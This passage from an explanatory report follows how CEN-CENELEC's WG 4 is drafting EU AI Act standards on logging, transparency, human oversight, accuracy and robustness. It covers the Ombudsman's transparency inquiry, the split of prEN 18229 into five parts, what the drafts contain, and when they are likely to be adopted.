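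It also rejected the rules for expert groups. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude companies that provide AI systems from JTC 21 and deprive it of technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but JTC 21 could disclose who employs its experts without excluding anyone. As for publication, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

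Anjinho was satisfied with much of the reply, but not with the part on transparency. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

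The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The outcome was announced two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission or CEN and CENELEC, whose rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part. Under those rules, the general public can first comment on a WG 4 draft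 at the public enquiry.

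## From two parts to five, and what the drafts contain

In October 2025, six weeks after the request's deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the late standards. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote, the second and last ballot on a standard, if the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC said the aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

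The boards did not publicly name the six drafts. According to ETUC, WG 2 had agreed its quality management draft by then, and WG 5 had shared its cybersecurity draft with the Commission. The six were probably the other six of the eight main standards, including both parts of WG 4's framework.

Normally, a working group revises its draft after the enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the result. Skipping that vote leaves the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard. A national body that finds a serious fault therefore has a reason to vote against a draft it might otherwise have approved with comments. Some JTC 21 experts voiced concerns about the boards' decisions, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The quality management standard could not skip the formal vote because its draft failed at the enquiry. The vote closed on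 11 June 2026, according to iTeh.

### How two parts became five

In February 2026 WG 4's framework, prEN 18229, still had two parts: one on logging, transparency and human oversight, the other on accuracy and robustness. On 11 March, the opening day of a JTC 21 plenary, ISS registered a Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight". By then Part 1 presumably covered only logging. WG 4 soon separated transparency from human oversight too, and on 29 May DIN opened a project for a Part 3 on human oversight alone.

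Portail Qualité's July 2026 list includes three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but nothing on accuracy or robustness. Those subjects returned as Parts 4 and 5. StandICT lists Part 4 as "Accuracy", and DIN gives 4 August as the start date for Part 5, "Robustness".

Part 2 is the most likely to mislead readers of the catalogues, because it used to cover accuracy and robustness and now covers transparency. DIN still lists it under the old title, with a description of the new subject. Portail Qualité and StandICT both call it "Transparency", so DIN's title is out of date. DIN's entry for Part 1 has the new title, "Logging", but describes the original single framework. The logging draft itself has the wrong number, prEN 18226-1, at the top of its pages.

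WG 4 does not appear to have published its reasons for the division. The most likely reason is to save time. It had sent the Commission a text on logging, transparency and human oversight in January, but only logging reached the enquiry in May. In a combined standard, logging would have had to wait for the other two. The division also means that one part can be voted down without the others failing too, which must have appealed to WG 4 after the quality management draft lost its vote.

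Having five parts instead of two makes it harder to keep the requirements consistent, which was the purpose of having one framework. The drafts on logging and human oversight each have their own section of terms from the AI Act. If WG 4 changes a definition in one part after an enquiry, it has to make the same change in the others, which may be at different stages.

### Logging

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must help to identify situations that may make the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to its substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus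 on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the 2026 changes marked.

BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 28 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry on the logging draft. Only the draft's contents list and opening pages are free to read, so the public can see which subjects it covers but not how strict most of its requirements are.

In the public sample, WG 4 sorts the events to log by the purposes in Article 12. Two clauses cover events that help people analyse hazardous situations. Others cover events that indicate a potential substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring after sale, and events that help the deployer. According to the introduction, the standard sets requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". So providers get a method for choosing events rather than a fixed list. This suits a standard for every kind of high-risk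 system, but it gives inspectors fewer specific items to check.

A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Suppose an employer buys a system to rank job applicants and then uses it to decide which existing staff to dismiss. A log that records the type of each request could reveal the new use, but a log of software errors would not.

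The draft has four clauses on remote biometric identification, which match the four minimum records in Article 12. At the football club that checks faces at its gates, the system would have to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Other clauses cover the storage, retention and protection of logs, privacy, and the "continual reassessment" of which events to record. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Reassessment matters because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, a point made in the introduction to the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging.

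That international standard sorts events by what triggers the record. Some triggers come from operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests. Others come from automated monitoring, such as attacks, unwanted bias and "model drift", in which a model's performance changes over time. The third category is human intervention. The standard also specifies what information each entry must contain and who may have access to it. Its classification can be combined with the European draft's. If a recruiter moves an applicant up the ranking, the international standard treats the intervention as a trigger, while under the European draft the provider would ask whether the record helps to monitor the system after sale.

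In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which ISO and IEC supply the technical specification, and the European standard fits it into the regulatory framework and adds the annex that links its clauses to the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 may also gain legal force of its own. In February 2026 ETUC expected it to support Article 12 "at least in part", if the Commission assessed it favourably.

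### The references in the logging draft

The logging draft has three normative references, meaning documents whose content forms part of its requirements: ISO/IEC 24970, the risk management standard prEN 18228 and the quality management standard EN 18286. None had been published as of May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, was only going out for enquiry that month. If WG 2 changes how providers identify hazardous situations, the events they have to log may change too.

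The Commission wants drafters to avoid chains of references and does not accept that a reference alone covers a legal requirement. The link to ISO/IEC 24970 seems to avoid a chain, because the version that went to ballot in November 2025 had no normative references of its own. The links to the two management standards are harder to judge, because those standards' own references also matter.

WG 4 has given every purpose in Article 12 its own clause and the biometric rules their own section. This supports a claim of coverage much better than a single instruction to follow ISO/IEC 24970 would. But a clause with the right heading could still consist mostly of a reference, so the decision will depend on the full text and on Annex ZA.

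A provider will also need all three of the other standards to apply the logging standard. The draft leaves the year blank for each of them. If the references stay undated, the latest edition will apply, so ISO and IEC could change the European requirements by revising their own standard. WG 4 could prevent this by citing specific editions once they exist.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures, whether built in or left for the deployer to implement, must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

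DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026. The table matches the Act's list with the headings in DIN's contents list, but only approximately, because one clause may serve several purposes.

| What Article 14(4) must enable the overseer to do | Closest clauses in the draft |
|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | 5.3.3 alert-triggered intervention; 5.3.4 continuous monitoring; 5.6.2 training material |
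| (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | 5.5.1 awareness; 5.5.2 testing |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | 5.6.1 interpretation support; 5.6.2 training material |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | 5.7.2 disregard; 5.7.3 override; 5.7.4 reverse |
| (e) intervene, or stop the system safely | 5.3.3 alert-triggered intervention; 5.7.5 safe state transition |

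Every element has at least one likely counterpart, although the decision not to use the system has no heading of its own. It may come under "Disregard" or the general clause before it.

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. An employer might carry out retrospective review by checking a sample of rejected applications each week. With alert-triggered intervention, a recruiter might step in whenever the system flags a type of career history it has rarely processed. Continuous monitoring means that an operator watches the system throughout its use, which suits systems such as those that control machinery.

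Retrospective review is the hardest of these to reconcile with Article 14, because reversing an output helps only while its effects can still be undone. A weekly check can put a rejected applicant back in the running if the job is still open, but it cannot undo an injury. WG 4 seems aware of the problem, since the draft has clauses on the time available to react and on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The clause on those cases could be one of the most useful if it requires providers to reduce the risk by other means, but it will weaken the standard if they only have to record that intervention is infeasible.

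The clause on testing for automation bias may go further than the Act, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. An inspector can check a test result more easily than a person's awareness. For example, a provider could insert twenty obviously wrong rankings among the real ones and count how many the recruiters correct. If they correct only four, an on-screen warning is not enough. The contents list does not specify what kind of test WG 4 has in mind.

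Another clause, headed "Limitations on residual risk", deals with measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. A limit here is sensible because a provider could otherwise sell a poorly designed system with instructions to supervise it closely, and leave the deployer to find the staff to do so. A clause on "overload and conflict" suggests that the drafters have also considered overseers who receive too many alerts or contradictory ones.

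For biometric systems, the draft has clauses on technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. These fit the Act's rule that two people must verify a match separately. The draft also has a clause on the reviewers' competence, which may conflict with the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards.

### Transparency, accuracy and robustness

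The public knows much less about the other three parts. The description of Part 2 promises terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency, for providers in every sector. Article 13 gives a better idea of what it has to contain. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state, among other things:

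- the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it
- foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people
- the oversight measures, and how to collect, store and interpret the logs
- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance

The item on particular groups is relevant to the recruitment system with weaker results for women, and gives WG 4 a legal basis for requiring the instructions to disclose the difference, even if the accuracy standard requires only an overall figure. The words "where appropriate" are open to interpretation, so the transparency standard would be more useful if it specified when a provider must report results by group.

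The drafts on logging and human oversight also have clauses on instructions for use, so a provider will have to assemble one set of instructions from at least three parts of the framework.

WG 4 has a title and a two-sentence description for accuracy, and DIN's entry for robustness has no description. Yet the group had finished its version of a combined text on both subjects by the end of January 2026 and planned to send it to the Commission. That text did not proceed to an enquiry, and the reason is unclear. The Commission may have objected, or the group may have decided that each subject needed more work.

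Part of the difficulty is that Article 15 sets demanding goals without numerical thresholds. A system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests measures such as backup systems for this.

ISO and IEC are working on documents that could supply some of the methods. One covers statistical ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Another, ISO/IEC 4213, is to cover the measurement of both recommendation and classification systems, which would help with a system that ranks job applicants. But neither document's methods can be used to determine how many mistakes are acceptable in recruitment.

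### Where the parts stood in December 2026

| Part | Subject | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | enquiry began 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | draft in DIN's catalogue with the date January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | title and scope, no public draft |
| 5 | Robustness | project began 4 August 2026, no public draft |

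CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry on Part 1 or Part 3. The date on Part 2 is probably that of the printed edition. DIN's edition of Part 3 is dated September 2026, but DIN published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. If the gap between publication and the printed date is the same, the transparency draft would come out in early December.

By contrast, the quality management standard has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Providers that follow it are now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but the presumption does not cover the articles WG 4 is working on.

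Its timetable allows a rough forecast for the logging and human oversight standards. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and it was adopted on 12 July and cited three months later. If the enquiry on logging lasted twelve weeks, as the one on WG 4's ethicist standard did, it closed on 20 August. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the logging standard in early February 2027, about three weeks before the Commission's request expires. They would adopt the human oversight standard in late March at the earliest, after the request expires. A favourable enquiry on Part 3 would save time by letting them skip the formal vote.

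Providers have more time than the standards bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the obligations for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the original deadline.

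If the drafts move at the same pace as EN 18286, the Commission could cite the logging standard in May 2027 and the human oversight standard that summer. The transparency standard would be ready around November, leaving companies almost no time to adapt. Accuracy and robustness would come later still unless WG 4 speeds up. A company that sells a recruitment system may therefore have to show in December 2027 that the system's accuracy is "appropriate" without a harmonised standard to follow.
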